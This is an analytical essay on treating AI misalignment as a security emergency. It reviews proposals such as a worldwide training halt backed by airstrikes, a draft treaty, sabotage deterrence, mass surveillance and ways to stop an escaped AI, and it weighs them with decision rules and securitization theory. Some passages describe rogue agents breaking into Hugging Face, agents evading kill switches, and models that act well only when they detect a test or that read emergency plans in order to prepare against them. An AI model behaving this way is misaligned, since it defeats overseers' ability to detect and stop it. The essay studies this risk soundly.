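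Part of the explanation is that hardly anyone has asked for ordinary rules to be set aside. Amodei wants legislation, and Sanders wants Congress to pass a ban. Irreplaceable, a new campaign group modeled on the nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s, wants to halt all frontier AI development. Its director told the Associated Press that a pause would give a slow-moving Congress time to write good laws. These speakers use urgency to argue for slowing the technology until normal procedure can catch up, whereas in securitization theory urgency is the reason for bypassing procedure.

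## Extraordinary measures proposed against misaligned AI

Some people have wanted governments to go further than Amodei or Sanders and do things that the usual rules forbid. Only proposals that would suspend a rule count as extraordinary, so a licence to train large models or a duty to report accidents does not qualify, however much it costs a company. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben et al., 2025) mentions several recent laws and bills that deal with loss of control, including California's Senate Bill 53, which makes large AI developers publish safety plans and report serious incidents. These measures also stay within ordinary politics. Bombing another country's data centre would be extraordinary, because the UN Charter forbids states to use force against one another except in self-defence or with the Security Council's authorization.

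Most of the proposed measures would take effect before anyone has built a dangerous system, and fewer deal with a system that has already escaped its operators. Gruetzemacher (2026) observes that researchers have written extensively about preventing loss of control but very little about what to do once it has happened.

### A worldwide halt

In March 2023 an open letter asked AI laboratories to pause their largest training runs for six months. Eliezer Yudkowsky replied in TIME magazine that this was far too little. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* (2023), he called for an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exception for governments or armed forces. He wanted states to shut down the big computer clusters, track every AI chip sold, and cap the computing power allowed for training, lowering the cap as methods improved. If intelligence showed that a country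 outside the agreement was building a cluster, he thought other states should be willing to destroy the cluster in an airstrike. He also thought states should accept some risk of nuclear war if necessary to prevent large training runs.

In his 2023 TIME article, Eliezer Yudkowsky told governments not to frame anything as a conflict between national interests, which makes the article as clear a macrosecuritizing move as Bernard Baruch's 1946 speech on atomic energy. He did not specify who would order an airstrike on a rogue data center or how good the intelligence would have to be. He also set no end date for the measures, and thought that making superhuman AI safe could easily take 30 years.

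Readers on the Effective Altruism Forum argued about whether Yudkowsky's proposal was unusual. Defenders said that any serious treaty against weapons of mass destruction implies force as a last resort. One pointed out that Israel had bombed a reactor in Iraq in 1981 and another in Syria in 2007 without starting a war. Critics answered that neither country had nuclear weapons, and that bombing Chinese data centres would be suicidal. The precedents show that a strong state can sometimes strike a weak one without starting a war, but they don't indicate what would follow a strike on China. The plan therefore depends on China joining the moratorium, as Yudkowsky hoped it would.

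### A draft treaty

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025) describes what such a moratorium might look like in law. The proposal, by four researchers at Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), calls for a coalition led by the United States and China. The coalition would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations, the basic calculations a computer performs, and monitor runs above 10²². Outside monitored sites, nobody could keep a cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025.

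The limits on training and on chips support each other. At full speed, 16 H100s perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, so they would take two years to reach the banned amount of computation, or about four years at half speed. A large secret run on unmonitored chips would therefore be too slow to be worthwhile. But better algorithms have been cutting the computation needed for a given level of ability to about a third each year. After three years at that rate, the computation needed would fall to a twenty-seventh, and a single H100 could do what once took 16. Scher and colleagues conclude that the coalition must also ban research into better training methods. Otherwise it would eventually have to monitor home computers, which they doubt is possible and think would be wrong.

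The research ban would affect a small profession. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff in total. American and Chinese officials could interview people who had worked on banned topics and track where they worked next, and each country would set penalties for illegal research. In a footnote, Scher and colleagues suggest that states might consider treating a deliberate attempt to build superintelligence as a crime against humanity.

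Countries that ratified the treaty would accept its limits by normal procedure, as they did with the Montreal Protocol. Most of the draft is therefore ordinary law, however strict, although an American research ban would probably face a challenge under the constitutional protection of free speech. Article XII is the extraordinary part. It would let a member state take "Protective Actions", ranging from cyber sabotage to military attacks on AI hardware, on credible evidence that anyone is developing superintelligence in breach of the rules or is about to. The target could be a country that had never signed. Sanctions and an appeal to the Security Council would normally come first, but not in an emergency. The attacking state would decide for itself whether to act. An Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, would review the action afterwards, but it seems unlikely to censure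 one of its own two members.

The draft's definitions also broaden the grounds for an attack. The coalition would presume that anyone who broke the training limits without permission was trying to build superintelligence, so a state could attack a data centre because somebody was training too large a model there, provided the attack was necessary and proportionate. Scher and colleagues base this on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, which applies when a state suffers an armed attack. Extending that right to cover a training run would be a large step even for lawyers who accept some pre-emptive strikes.

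Scher and colleagues specify more carefully than Yudkowsky did how the use of force would end. The attacking state would have to announce its targets and its conditions for stopping, and it could not annex territory. It would stop when the coalition certified that the activity had ceased, when the other side had given up or destroyed its chips, or when the attacker decided that the threat was over. The treaty has no end date, and the halt it imposes could last for decades. A state could leave on 12 months' notice, but it would first have to surrender or disable its large clusters and chip-making equipment. The others could still attack it afterwards, so in practice no state could leave and build superintelligence.

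### Sabotage without a treaty

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect rival states to restrain one another without an agreement. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction that deters nuclear powers from attacking each other. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was then head of Scale AI, which prepares training data.

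Suppose a state sees a rival trying to gain dominance through AI. The rival may lose control of its system, which would endanger every country, or keep control and perhaps dominate everyone else. Either possibility gives the state a reason to sabotage the project, at first perhaps by secretly disrupting a training run and eventually by attacking data centres. The rival does not make the attempt because it expects this response.

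Misalignment is only half of this reasoning, since the state would have a motive for sabotage even if it were sure its rival's AI would obey orders. The threatened state also judges the threat alone, with no council to review its actions. It must decide how large a rival project has to be before it counts as a bid for dominance, and Hendrycks and colleagues list defining such thresholds among the problems with no tidy solution. They suggest that states tell each other in advance how they would escalate, let rivals see into their data centres, and build those data centres far from cities, since people live near some of the targets.

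Hendrycks and colleagues present Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) largely as a description of the great powers' current situation, but they also recommend deterrence as one of the three parts of their strategy. Deterrence would require states to maintain the threat of sabotage for as long as anyone could start another AI project, whereas a single act of sabotage could end with the project it targeted.

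### Surveillance and a crash programme

*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, considers surveillance far more intrusive than the monitoring of home computers that Scher and colleagues want to avoid. Bostrom imagined the invention of a means of mass destruction so cheap and simple that a few people could use it. He argued that civilization might then survive only with much stronger global governance and with policing good enough to stop almost anyone before they acted. In his most extreme illustration, everybody wears a device with cameras and microphones. Software screens the recordings, and officers review anything suspicious and can send police at once. He estimated that if the cost fell to about $140 per person a year, the system would take less than 1 per cent of world income.

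Bostrom did not recommend building this surveillance system, and he warned that even one kept in reserve would be dangerous because somebody might turn it on for other reasons. Most of his examples concern misuse, but the argument would extend to misalignment if a careless hobbyist could train a dangerous AI at home. The surveillance would then have to continue for as long as people knew how to train one.

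In November 2024, by contrast, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to acquire artificial general intelligence, meaning AI at least as capable as people in every kind of mental work. It also wanted the defence secretary to give the AI industry's supplies the government's highest priority rating, so that suppliers would have to fill those orders before any others.

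The rating would override private contracts, but under existing law, and Congress would vote for the money in the usual way. The original Manhattan Project, whose spending Hendrycks and colleagues put at 0.4 per cent of American national income, was kept secret from nearly everyone in Congress. By that standard the commission's programme is barely extraordinary. The commission proposed it out of fear that China would develop advanced AI first, not as a defence against misalignment. Katzke and Futerman's objection that a race leaves less time to learn how to control the resulting AI applies directly to the programme.

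### After a system has escaped

The mildest plans for loss of control would not suspend any normal rules. In the RAND Corporation report *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) call on governments and developers to build stronger safety cultures and more secure systems. In *AI Loss of Control Risk*, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026) apply "indications and warning", the method intelligence analysts use to decide in advance which signs would mean that an attack was coming. Agreed signs would at least give an emergency plan a trigger that had been thought through beforehand. Gruetzemacher divides the work after an escape into containing the system, neutralizing it, and making society resilient enough to get through the damage.

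Officials would first have to work out what was happening. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which people playing the president's most senior security advisers had to recommend a response to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. One of their main needs was to attribute the attack correctly. Even OpenAI, which had the logs, took a week to recognize its own agents' activity at Hugging Face.

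*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines three measures for the worst case, in which a rogue AI has spread across the world's computers and is about to cause a catastrophe. A state could in principle carry out each measure quickly and alone. The first is a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, a burst of energy from a nuclear explosion that damages electronics over a wide area. The second is shutting down the global internet, and the third is releasing a specialized AI to hunt the rogue one.

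None of these measures is sure to work, and all of them could do great harm to bystanders. A nuclear electromagnetic pulse would also violate the 1963 test ban treaty. An internet shutdown would cut off hospitals and banks along with the AI. A program sent to hunt down the AI would presumably have to enter computers without their owners' consent.

### What American emergency law allows

An American president who wanted to act at once would have to use existing powers rather than wait for a treaty or a new statute. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), a research group, reviewed those powers in *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* (2024) and concluded that they could not support a full system for tracking and licensing advanced AI, though several might support part of one.

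The broadest of these measures is the Defense Production Act, which dates from the Korean War and does not require a declared emergency. It lets the president make companies put government contracts first, and "allocate materials, services, and facilities" for national defence, a term Congress has defined broadly. In theory the president could reserve scarce AI chips for developers that met safety rules, or order the others to work on something less dangerous. LawAI calls this an unprecedentedly aggressive use of the act. According to a LawAI commentary, the government rationed copper and aluminium during the Korean War, but no president has used the allocation power since the Cold War ended. During the pandemic officials used the act to increase production of masks and ventilators, and a court might view an order to reduce production differently. The 2019 renewal of the act ran only until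 September 2025, so any later use depends on Congress extending it again.

The act also covers much milder steps. President Biden relied on it for the reporting requirements in his 2023 executive order. Researchers at the Mercatus Center, a free-market institute, argue that he had no statutory authority for parts of that order, while LawAI found that the objections critics had raised by mid-2024 were legally dubious. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before any court had settled the matter. Another section allows the president to approve voluntary agreements between companies and protects participants from antitrust lawsuits. LawAI suggests that AI laboratories could use it to agree on a pause or a slower pace. Such an agreement would suit Amodei's plan for an industry-wide wait better than government compulsion would.

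The International Emergency Economic Powers Act allows the president, after declaring a national emergency, to investigate, regulate or prohibit transactions that involve a foreign country or foreign national. Presidents often declare such emergencies, and when LawAI wrote, 65 of the 71 declared since 1976 had rested wholly or mainly on this act. The government could use it to make foreign companies meet safety conditions before selling AI in the United States, or to make American laboratories pass safety tests before selling abroad. But the threat must come at least substantially from outside the country. A misaligned system that an American company had trained in the United States for American customers would be unlikely to qualify unless someone found foreign involvement.

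Section 606(c) of the Communications Act of 1934 comes closest to a power to shut AI down. In a declared emergency, the US president may close or seize devices that emit electromagnetic radiation and could serve as navigational aids beyond five miles. That wording could arguably cover most computers and data centres. LawAI reports that nobody has ever used the power and doubts that courts would accept it as a basis for controlling AI.

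Even cutting off a system's electricity, which looks simpler, would be difficult. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) examines the case in which officials would most want to cut the power, a moderately dangerous system running on hardware they can identify, and finds that neither federal nor state officials could do it both quickly and lawfully. If the company would not stop the system itself, the realistic route would be a court order. Officials might also have trouble finding the machines, and backup generators kept data centres running in two recent cases when they lost their connection to the grid. The paper adds that current proposals mostly settle who should decide to stop a system and neglect how to do it. A system that could keep itself running in several places would be even harder to stop. Euronews' *'Sovereign AI agents' could evade every kill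 switch and threaten national security* (2026) covers a paper arguing that agents that never stop are a greater danger than agents that go rogue on a task.

In October 2026 the US Energy Department used an emergency power on data centres, though its purpose was to prevent blackouts in the mid-Atlantic states. According to The National's *Emergency order by US to 'prevent blackouts' could affect data centres* (2026), the grid operator could direct data centres to switch to their backup generators. This would reduce load on the grid while keeping the computers running, so the same generators would hinder officials trying to stop a rogue AI by cutting its power.

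### Who bears the force

The first five proposals in the table would apply before a dangerous system exists, and the last two after one has escaped.

| Proposal | Trigger | Who decides | Rule overridden | Who bears the force | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global halt (Yudkowsky) | A country outside the halt builds a large cluster | Not settled | Ban on the use of force | That country, and people near the site | No date; safety could take 30 years |
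| Protective Actions (Scher and colleagues) | Credible evidence of forbidden AI work, under way or imminent | Any member state, with review afterwards | Ban on the use of force | States and owners of AI hardware | Work stops, chips go, or the attacker declares the threat over |
| MAIM (Hendrycks and colleagues) | A rival's bid for AI dominance | The threatened state | Sovereignty; ban on the use of force | The rival's project, perhaps its neighbours | The project stops, but the threat remains |
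| Mass surveillance (Bostrom) | An invention that lets a few people destroy a great deal | National governments, under stronger global governance | Privacy | Everyone | When the invention is no longer dangerous |
| Crash programme (US-China Commission) | Fear that China will lead | Congress and the defence secretary | Private contracts | Suppliers and their other customers | When the United States has the technology |
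| Cutting the power (Colgan and colleagues) | An escaped AI that its company does not stop | Most realistically, a court | None, if a court orders it | The data centre and its customers | When the court lifts its order |
| Pulse, internet shutdown or hunter AI (Vermeer) | A rogue AI spread worldwide, with catastrophe imminent | Any state able to act alone | Test ban treaty; rights of network and computer owners | Anyone who relies on the affected systems | The internet can be restored; burnt-out electronics must be replaced |

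Almost all of this force would fall on people, companies and governments. Before a dangerous AI exists, a government can only stop whoever might build one, and under Bostrom's surveillance that could be anybody. After an escape, officials can take away the machines the AI runs on, but those belong to somebody. A court cannot fine or imprison the AI itself, and if Salib and Goldstein are right, threats would hardly deter it. The hunter AI is the only measure in the table aimed at the rogue system itself, and even that would run through other people's computers.

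None of the five proposals requires officials to show that a particular system is misaligned. Before an escape, they would look at chips, electricity bills, researchers' careers and foreign governments' plans. Scher and colleagues argue that nobody can reliably predict when a system will develop dangerous capabilities, so the coalition has to stop well short of them. Whether this justifies force depends on the argument from emergency. But under Article XII, a country that secretly trained an aligned model above the limit could lose its data centre to an air strike, just as it could if the model were misaligned.

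## The argument from emergency and its premises

People who want governments to use force before anyone has built a dangerous AI system seldom set out their reasoning in full. Most of them rely on six premises:

1. A catastrophe caused by misaligned AI would be irreversible.
2. Little time is left to prevent one.
3. Ordinary politics is too slow to do it.
4. The proposed measure would work.
5. The measure would do less harm than it prevents.
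6. The measure will end when the danger has passed.

If all six premises hold, a government may be right to break rules that it should normally keep. Some measures depend on the premises more than others. Officials need to know when misalignment will stop being a danger if they want a worldwide ban, but they hardly need to know this to cut the power to one data centre for a week.

### Irreversible harm and short time

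Airliners became safe partly because investigators studied each crash and manufacturers fixed what had gone wrong. Human extinction would leave nobody to do this, and an AI system that had copied itself onto computers around the world might be impossible to recall. People who wait for proof of the danger may therefore get it too late to act on it.

Sceptics doubt that AI could threaten human survival. Milton Mueller's *The Myth of AGI* finds three related fallacies behind doomsday scenarios about artificial general intelligence (AGI). A later version of the article, *Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), calls AGI an illusion that distorts and distracts digital governance. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) argues that AGI has attracted investment and political attention without a clear definition or proof that it is feasible. Cremer and Kemp, who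 study existential risk themselves, write in *Democratising Risk* (2024) that the account of how AI would cause extinction is far from complete and depends on guesses about a system that nobody has built.

A law triggered by the arrival of AGI would be hard to apply while people disagree about what AGI is, as the sceptics argue. But a system can do harm without meeting any definition of AGI, as the agents that broke into Hugging Face did. That intrusion was reversible, so it is weak evidence about the chance of an irreversible catastrophe. Extraordinary measures can also do irreversible harm, for example if an air strike on a data centre started a nuclear war.

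Opinions differ widely on how close AGI is. Perry World House's *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* quotes Sam Altman's claim that "the takeoff has started". In February 2026, Salvaggio's *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought* disputed a Nature commentary claiming that AGI had already arrived. Tech Policy Press' *Most researchers do not believe AGI is imminent* cites a survey of 475 AI researchers, in which 76 per cent of respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* adds that the companies building large models keep promising AGI soon, and that this promise tilts AI policy debates in their favour.

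The survey dates from early 2025, more than a year before the Hugging Face intrusion, and AI has advanced considerably since. It also concerned general intelligence, and a narrower system might be dangerous sooner. Still, the case for a worldwide halt depends on how much time remains. If decades remain, legislatures can act by normal procedure, but if only weeks remain, nobody can negotiate a treaty or build the means to enforce one. No forecast is precise enough to show that the remaining time falls between these extremes.

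### Slow politics and untested remedies

Ordinary politics has often been slow. The Security Council's long argument over climate change ended in a veto, and Congress has not yet agreed to require reports of AI incidents. Someone who expects a catastrophe within five years has good reason to worry about this slowness.

But legislatures can act quickly when their members agree, as the French parliament did over COVID-19. Cremer and Kemp note that the United States adopted the Patriot Act 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001. With AI, the delay comes mostly from disagreement about the danger. Declaring an emergency would leave that disagreement unresolved and let one side act without persuading the other.

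Cremer and Kemp also give an example of diplomacy restraining a military technology. During the Vietnam War, the United States tried to lengthen the monsoon to disrupt enemy supplies. A 1976 convention banned the hostile use of such techniques and seems to have curtailed research into them. The precedent is only modestly encouraging, because governments expect a far greater military advantage from AI than weather weapons ever seemed likely to give.

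Whether a measure would work depends on its target. The case is strongest for limits on computing power, because training the largest models takes thousands of specialized chips in buildings that are hard to hide. The case for surveillance of people is weaker. Cremer and Kemp find little to no evidence that mass surveillance has prevented terrorist attacks in the United States, and they point out that the organizations able to run it, such as armed forces and large technology firms, are often the ones creating the dangerous technology.

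They also cite a study of natural disasters, which found that more people died where governments used more emergency provisions, even after accounting for the size and severity of the disaster. This is a correlation, and governments may have used more powers where things were going badly for other reasons. But it is at least a reason not to assume that emergency powers save lives.

### A rule for weighing the measure against the danger

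The claim that a measure would do less harm than it prevents can be written as a rule. A government should act if

p × r × L > C + q × M

where p is the chance of catastrophe without the measure, r is the share of that chance which the measure removes, and L is the loss if the catastrophe happens. On the other side, C is the cost of the measure when officials use it as intended, q is the chance that somebody abuses it, and M is the harm of the abuse.

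Suppose that L is 100, p is 5 per cent, C is 0.4, q is 10 per cent and M is 10. The right-hand side is then 0.4 + 1.0, or 1.4. If the measure removes a fifth of the danger, the benefit is 1.0 and the government should not act. If it removes half, the benefit is 2.5 and the government should act. The measure breaks even when r, the share of the danger it removes, is 28 per cent.

| r | p | q | Benefit | Cost | Act? |
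|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5% | 10% | 1.0 | 1.4 | No |
| 50% | 5% | 10% | 2.5 | 1.4 | Yes |
| 50% | 2% | 10% | 1.0 | 1.4 | No |
| 50% | 5% | 30% | 2.5 | 3.4 | No |

These numbers are invented, but the lower rows show that small changes can reverse the answer. Informed people disagree about p by far more than the difference between 2 and 5 per cent.

Cremer and Kemp give reasons to set q high. They argue that governments tend to use emergencies to strengthen their authority and hide it from view, a habit they call the "Stomp Reflex". Greater fears justify greater powers, so the fear of extinction could justify almost anything. They think existential risk research is especially easy to misuse because some of its best-known authors have already recommended extreme measures. Nick Bostrom, for example, argued that if a country went ahead, outside any treaty control, with a technology that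 could cause extinction, it would be committing an act of aggression that justified violating its sovereignty. Article XII of the draft treaty rests on similar reasoning.

Cremer and Kemp compare these researchers to Marx, whose ideas Stalin used for purposes Marx never intended, and do not accuse them of wanting a dictatorship. Cremer and Kemp want citizens' assemblies to deliberate on proposed measures and ordinary people to approve them before governments adopt them, since those people would bear the risks. This would probably lower q, but not to zero, because an elected Congress passed the Patriot Act by large majorities. They also prefer bans and moratoriums to surveillance, but a worldwide ban on training large models would need inspectors and some response to cheating, which could bring back much of the surveillance and force they want to avoid.

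### What the rule leaves out

The rule compares a measure with doing nothing, but the real alternative is usually an ordinary law. Suppose a testing requirement would remove 30 per cent of the danger and impose a burden of 0.2, with no risk of abuse. Its net benefit would be 1.5 − 0.2 = 1.3. The emergency measure that removes half the danger satisfies the rule, but it is the worse choice because its net benefit is only 1.1.

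The rule also counts the violation of rights as just one more harm to be weighed. It would let a government imprison every AI researcher in the country if the benefits outweighed the harms, and it ignores who bears those harms. A family living beside a data centre might reasonably object to an air strike that would kill them to slightly improve everyone else's chances.

The rule also treats each alarm as a separate decision. If officials invoke the same 5 per cent danger ten times and give up 1.4 each time, they give up 14 in total to prevent an expected loss of only 5. After nine false alarms, people may also ignore the tenth, which would lower r when the danger is real.

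A very large L causes a different problem. Cremer and Kemp criticize Bostrom for counting the people who might live in the distant future, perhaps 10⁵⁴ of them. On that scale, even a tiny reduction in the risk of extinction is worth more than saving a billion lives. If L in the example were a billion instead of 100, a one-in-a-million danger would justify a measure that removed only 1 per cent of it, since the benefit would be 10 against a cost of 1.4. Philosophers call this fanaticism. Supporters of emergency measures can avoid it by counting only people alive now, whose deaths would be a large enough loss for most purposes. They then need better evidence for p.

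### Who decides that there is an emergency

Someone has to make these estimates, and the official who would receive the new powers is badly placed to judge how likely they are to be abused. Carl Schmitt thought that no rule could solve this problem. In *Political Theology* (1922), he defined the sovereign as whoever decides on the exception, meaning the situation in which normal law no longer applies. He argued that laws are written for normal conditions, and that no constitution can describe every emergency in advance or list every measure one might require. In his view, someone must therefore decide whether an emergency exists and what to do about it, and that person holds supreme power whatever the constitution says.

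Honig (2014) explains in *Three Models of Emergency Politics* that Schmitt's followers think democracies hide this power behind endless talk, and that a crisis reveals it. AI could easily produce such a crisis. If advisers told a president that an AI system had escaped and was spreading by the minute, the president would have little time to wait for a congressional hearing.

In *Thinking in an Emergency* (2011), Elaine Scarry argues that people can both think and act quickly in an emergency if they deliberate beforehand and turn their conclusions into procedures to follow. She told David Johnson of the Boston Review that a surgeon may have to invent one step on the spot but has rehearsed the other nine. Honig describes Scarry's example of communities in Saskatchewan whose mutual aid contracts specify who will bring which tool to a flood or fire, so that they don't all bring shovels. Honig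 adds the example of the 2013 Boston Marathon bombing, when responders followed a plan to spread the injured among the city's hospitals, and everyone who reached a hospital alive survived.

Setting rules in advance would suit much of the AI problem. A rule requiring a halt after any alert, pending an investigation, would have stopped the run that OpenAI's staff let continue in June 2026. Governments could decide beforehand what evidence justifies shutting down a data centre, who gives the order, how long it lasts and which court reviews it. These rules would take time to write, but a legislature could debate them before they were needed.

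Schmitt could still point to the surgeon's tenth step. Honig contrasts Scarry's emergencies with the AIDS crisis, which was unprecedented. The American government largely ignored it until activists forced a response, and a government can't rehearse for a danger it ignores. Scarry has a partial answer in the Kobe earthquake of 1995, after which members of Japanese neighbourhood associations helped clear the rubble. They had never practised for an earthquake, but they were used to looking after their streets together. Unlike an earthquake, a capable misaligned AI might read a published emergency plan and prepare for it. Some details would therefore have to stay secret, which would make them harder to debate.

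### Floyd's criteria

In *Symposium introduction*, Rita Floyd summarizes a theory of when securitization is morally permissible. The theory, which she adapts from the just war tradition, has five criteria for starting a securitization, three for conducting it and three for ending it. Applying these criteria to a worldwide halt on large training runs, enforced by air strikes if necessary, shows which parts of the argument are weakest.

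The just reason is an objective existential threat, meaning one sufficiently likely to destroy the threatened thing or its essential character. Floyd includes dangers that people cause unintentionally, so misalignment is the right kind of threat. Whether it is likely enough is still disputed, and Floyd holds that if it is not, none of the other criteria can be met.

A just referent must satisfy basic human needs. According to a footnote in *The morality of security* (Floyd, Loader and colleagues, 2022), democracies are the only states that qualify, because only they protect people's autonomy. Human beings qualify in their own right. A halt to protect humanity therefore passes this test easily. A halt to protect the Chinese state would not, though China could join a halt on behalf of humanity.

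Right intention means that those who securitize must sincerely want to protect whatever they said was in danger. *Just Initiation of Securitization* (Floyd 2019) treats this as a condition separate from proportionality. A government that used the halt to keep its lead over a rival would not meet this condition. Sincerity is hard to observe, but a government that stopped work at its own laboratories first would give some evidence of it.

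Proportionality at the outset resembles the decision rule, except that only protecting the referent object counts as a benefit. An American official could not add in the advantage of a weaker China. Chance of success requires that the halt be more likely to succeed than less harmful alternatives. The case for air strikes is weakest on this criterion, because governments have barely tried compulsory testing or incident reports. Floyd does not require them to try everything else first, but they need evidence that the alternatives would do worse. In her theory, last resort instead helps to turn a permission to securitize into a duty, as *When is securitization morally required* explains.

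The halt also faces problems under the criteria for conduct. Measures must address only the threat that justified them, but a strike under the draft treaty could destroy a harmless model. The necessity criterion requires measures to be effective, to aim at the least overall harm, and to do less harm to the people they protect than abandoning the emergency would. A strike on a nuclear power might well fail this criterion. The discrimination criterion requires respect for certain human rights during the emergency. This seems at least to rule out killing people who live near the site if the attacker could disable it another way.

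An order to shut down one escaped system would meet these criteria much more easily than a worldwide halt would. Floyd makes the criteria strict on purpose, and she admits that no real securitization may ever have met them.

In the same symposium, the criminologist Ian Loader objects that her tests take time, because officials would have to gather evidence and compare possible futures just when they felt they had to act. Scarry's method would help here too, since officials could apply the tests to a proposed measure before an emergency and then check only the facts of the case during one.

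### How the emergency would end

Under Floyd's criteria, a government must end a securitization when it has neutralized the threat. It should preferably announce this publicly and withdraw the measures at once, and it must then try to prevent a relapse. Officials can judge whether an epidemic has subsided by counting hospital admissions, and astronomers can watch an asteroid pass.

No comparable event would show that misalignment had ended. A model that behaves well in every test may be aligned, or it may be able to tell that it is being tested and behave well for that reason. A year without incidents might mean that the emergency measures were working, that the danger had always been small, or that something had gone wrong unnoticed. Even a convincing proof that one model was safe would not cover the next one, and people would still know how to train such systems. Officials might be blamed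 for a disaster if they lifted the measures too early, but probably no one would ever find out if they kept them too long.

Supporters of emergency powers can reply that these powers often lapse, as most of those from COVID-19 did. But doctors could see that disease receding, and governments have found it much harder to wind down measures against less visible dangers. In her response to Floyd, the legal scholar Fiona de Londras looks at what followed Resolution 1373, which the UN Security Council adopted unanimously 17 days after the September 11 attacks. It obliged every member state to change its criminal law permanently. The UN's counterterrorism bodies have time-limited mandates, but the UN always renews them. De Londras doubts that anyone could now undo these changes and asks whether measures designed to be permanent count as exceptional at all.

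Nuclear weapons provide an older precedent. In the mid-twentieth century, Clinton Rossiter argued that the nuclear age was a "chronic emergency" in which people would have to give presidents and prime ministers more and more power (Frykholm, 2012, *Thinking in an Emergency, by Elaine Scarry*). American presidents can still order a nuclear attack on their own authority, decades after the Cold War ended.

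The decision rule shows why duration matters. Suppose that the cost of 0.4 and the 10 per cent chance of abuse in the earlier example both cover four years. If the measure removes half the danger, it passes. Over 30 years, the time Yudkowsky thought it might take to make superhuman AI safe, the same rates would give a cost of 3.0 and a chance of abuse of about 55 per cent. The cost and the expected harm from abuse would total 8.5, while removing the entire danger would be worth only 5. With half the danger removed, the measure stops being worthwhile after about seven years. The danger might also grow over that time, so a supporter of a long halt has to argue that it would grow faster than the combined cost and risk of abuse.

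A sunset clause, which makes powers lapse unless the legislature votes to renew them, would help by forcing officials to defend an extension, but it offers little protection if renewal becomes a habit. President Jimmy Carter declared a national emergency over Iran in November 1979, and US presidents have renewed it every year for more than four decades.

Another reply is that a permanent danger calls for a permanent measure, as with the ban on chemical weapons. That may be true, but anyone who argues this can no longer claim that the measure will end. There is also time to debate a ban meant to last for generations, if necessary while a short emergency order is in force, and a government that wants such a ban should have to win consent for it as ordinary law.

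Emergency powers are easier to end if they apply to a particular incident. Investigators can establish with reasonable confidence that a company has shut down a named system, revoked its access and deleted the known copies. If officials' special powers legally expired at that point, and a court could check whether it had been reached, the emergency would have an observable end even though misalignment does not.

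## What a national security framing gains

A finance minister may give a security agency money that she would refuse a university, and parliament will approve it through its normal procedures. Many people who want governments to treat misalignment as a national security matter are hoping for this kind of help, which falls well short of securitization in the strict sense.

People who frame AI misalignment as a national security threat can hope for five benefits. Presidents and prime ministers see their security advisers constantly, so a danger on the advisers' agenda gets their attention. Security budgets are large, and few legislators like to vote against them. Security law can compel companies to hand over information they would rather keep. Officials with clearances have unpublished knowledge about weapons and hacking, and secure places to test dangerous systems. Finally, security agencies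 are staffed around the clock, so they can act while a regulator is still consulting.

Each of these might help with misalignment, or it might help only against hackers, weapons and rival states.

### The precedent of HIV/AIDS

HIV/AIDS had no human adversary either, and enough time has passed to judge what calling it a security threat achieved. In January 2000 Al Gore, then the American vice president, chaired the UN Security Council's first debate on the disease. That July the Council adopted Resolution 1308, which warned that the pandemic, "if unchecked, may pose a risk to stability and security". That warning is much weaker than a claim that survival is at stake, and the resolution suspended no rules. The UN's record lists the subject of *Resolution 1308 (2000)* as HIV prevention training for peacekeepers.

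In January 2003 President George W. Bush proposed a much larger sum, $15 billion over five years for AIDS relief in Africa and the Caribbean, nearly $10 billion of it new money. Congress approved the programme, PEPFAR, within months, and it became the largest commitment any country had made to fighting a single disease.

The timing suggests that the security framing helped, but Bush gave other reasons. He called the plan "a work of mercy" and pointed out that the yearly cost of treating a patient had fallen from $12,000 to under $300. Churches and AIDS activists had also lobbied for it. Rushton's *Framing AIDS* compares security with development and human rights as ways of making the disease a political priority. Campaigners used all these arguments in the same few years, so nobody can say how many of the billions each one raised. The security framing more clearly helped to get peacekeepers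 trained, since the Security Council would otherwise have had little reason to discuss it.

In *Should HIV/AIDS be securitized?* (2006), Stefan Elbe accepted that the language of security could bring awareness and resources, but he expected it to shift the response from civil society to armies and intelligence agencies. He also feared that states would spend the money on their own elites and soldiers first. PEPFAR instead paid to treat millions of foreign civilians, but its sponsor had presented it as charity, whereas the resolution on security was about soldiers.

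*HIV/AIDS and securitization theory* (McInnes and Rushton, 2013) argues that a securitization can weaken when people's understanding of the facts changes, and that this happened with HIV/AIDS. Around 2000, many analysts expected the disease to severely weaken African armies and bring down governments. Later research gave less support to these fears, though people were still dying in huge numbers. Misalignment research could lose its funding in the same way if ministers justified the funding by predicting a disaster within two years and the disaster did not come.

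### Money for AI security

Britain has gone furthest in building a public body for this work, AISI. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* describes it as the best-funded government-backed AI body in the world. Congress allowed its American counterpart up to $10 million in 2024. AISI had more than 100 technical staff by 2025. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* describes it as a directorate of the science ministry, DSIT, so it is not an intelligence agency.

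Britain set up the AI Safety Institute in 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. DSIT said in its announcement, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, that the new name reflected a focus on dangers such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, but that the institute's work would not change.

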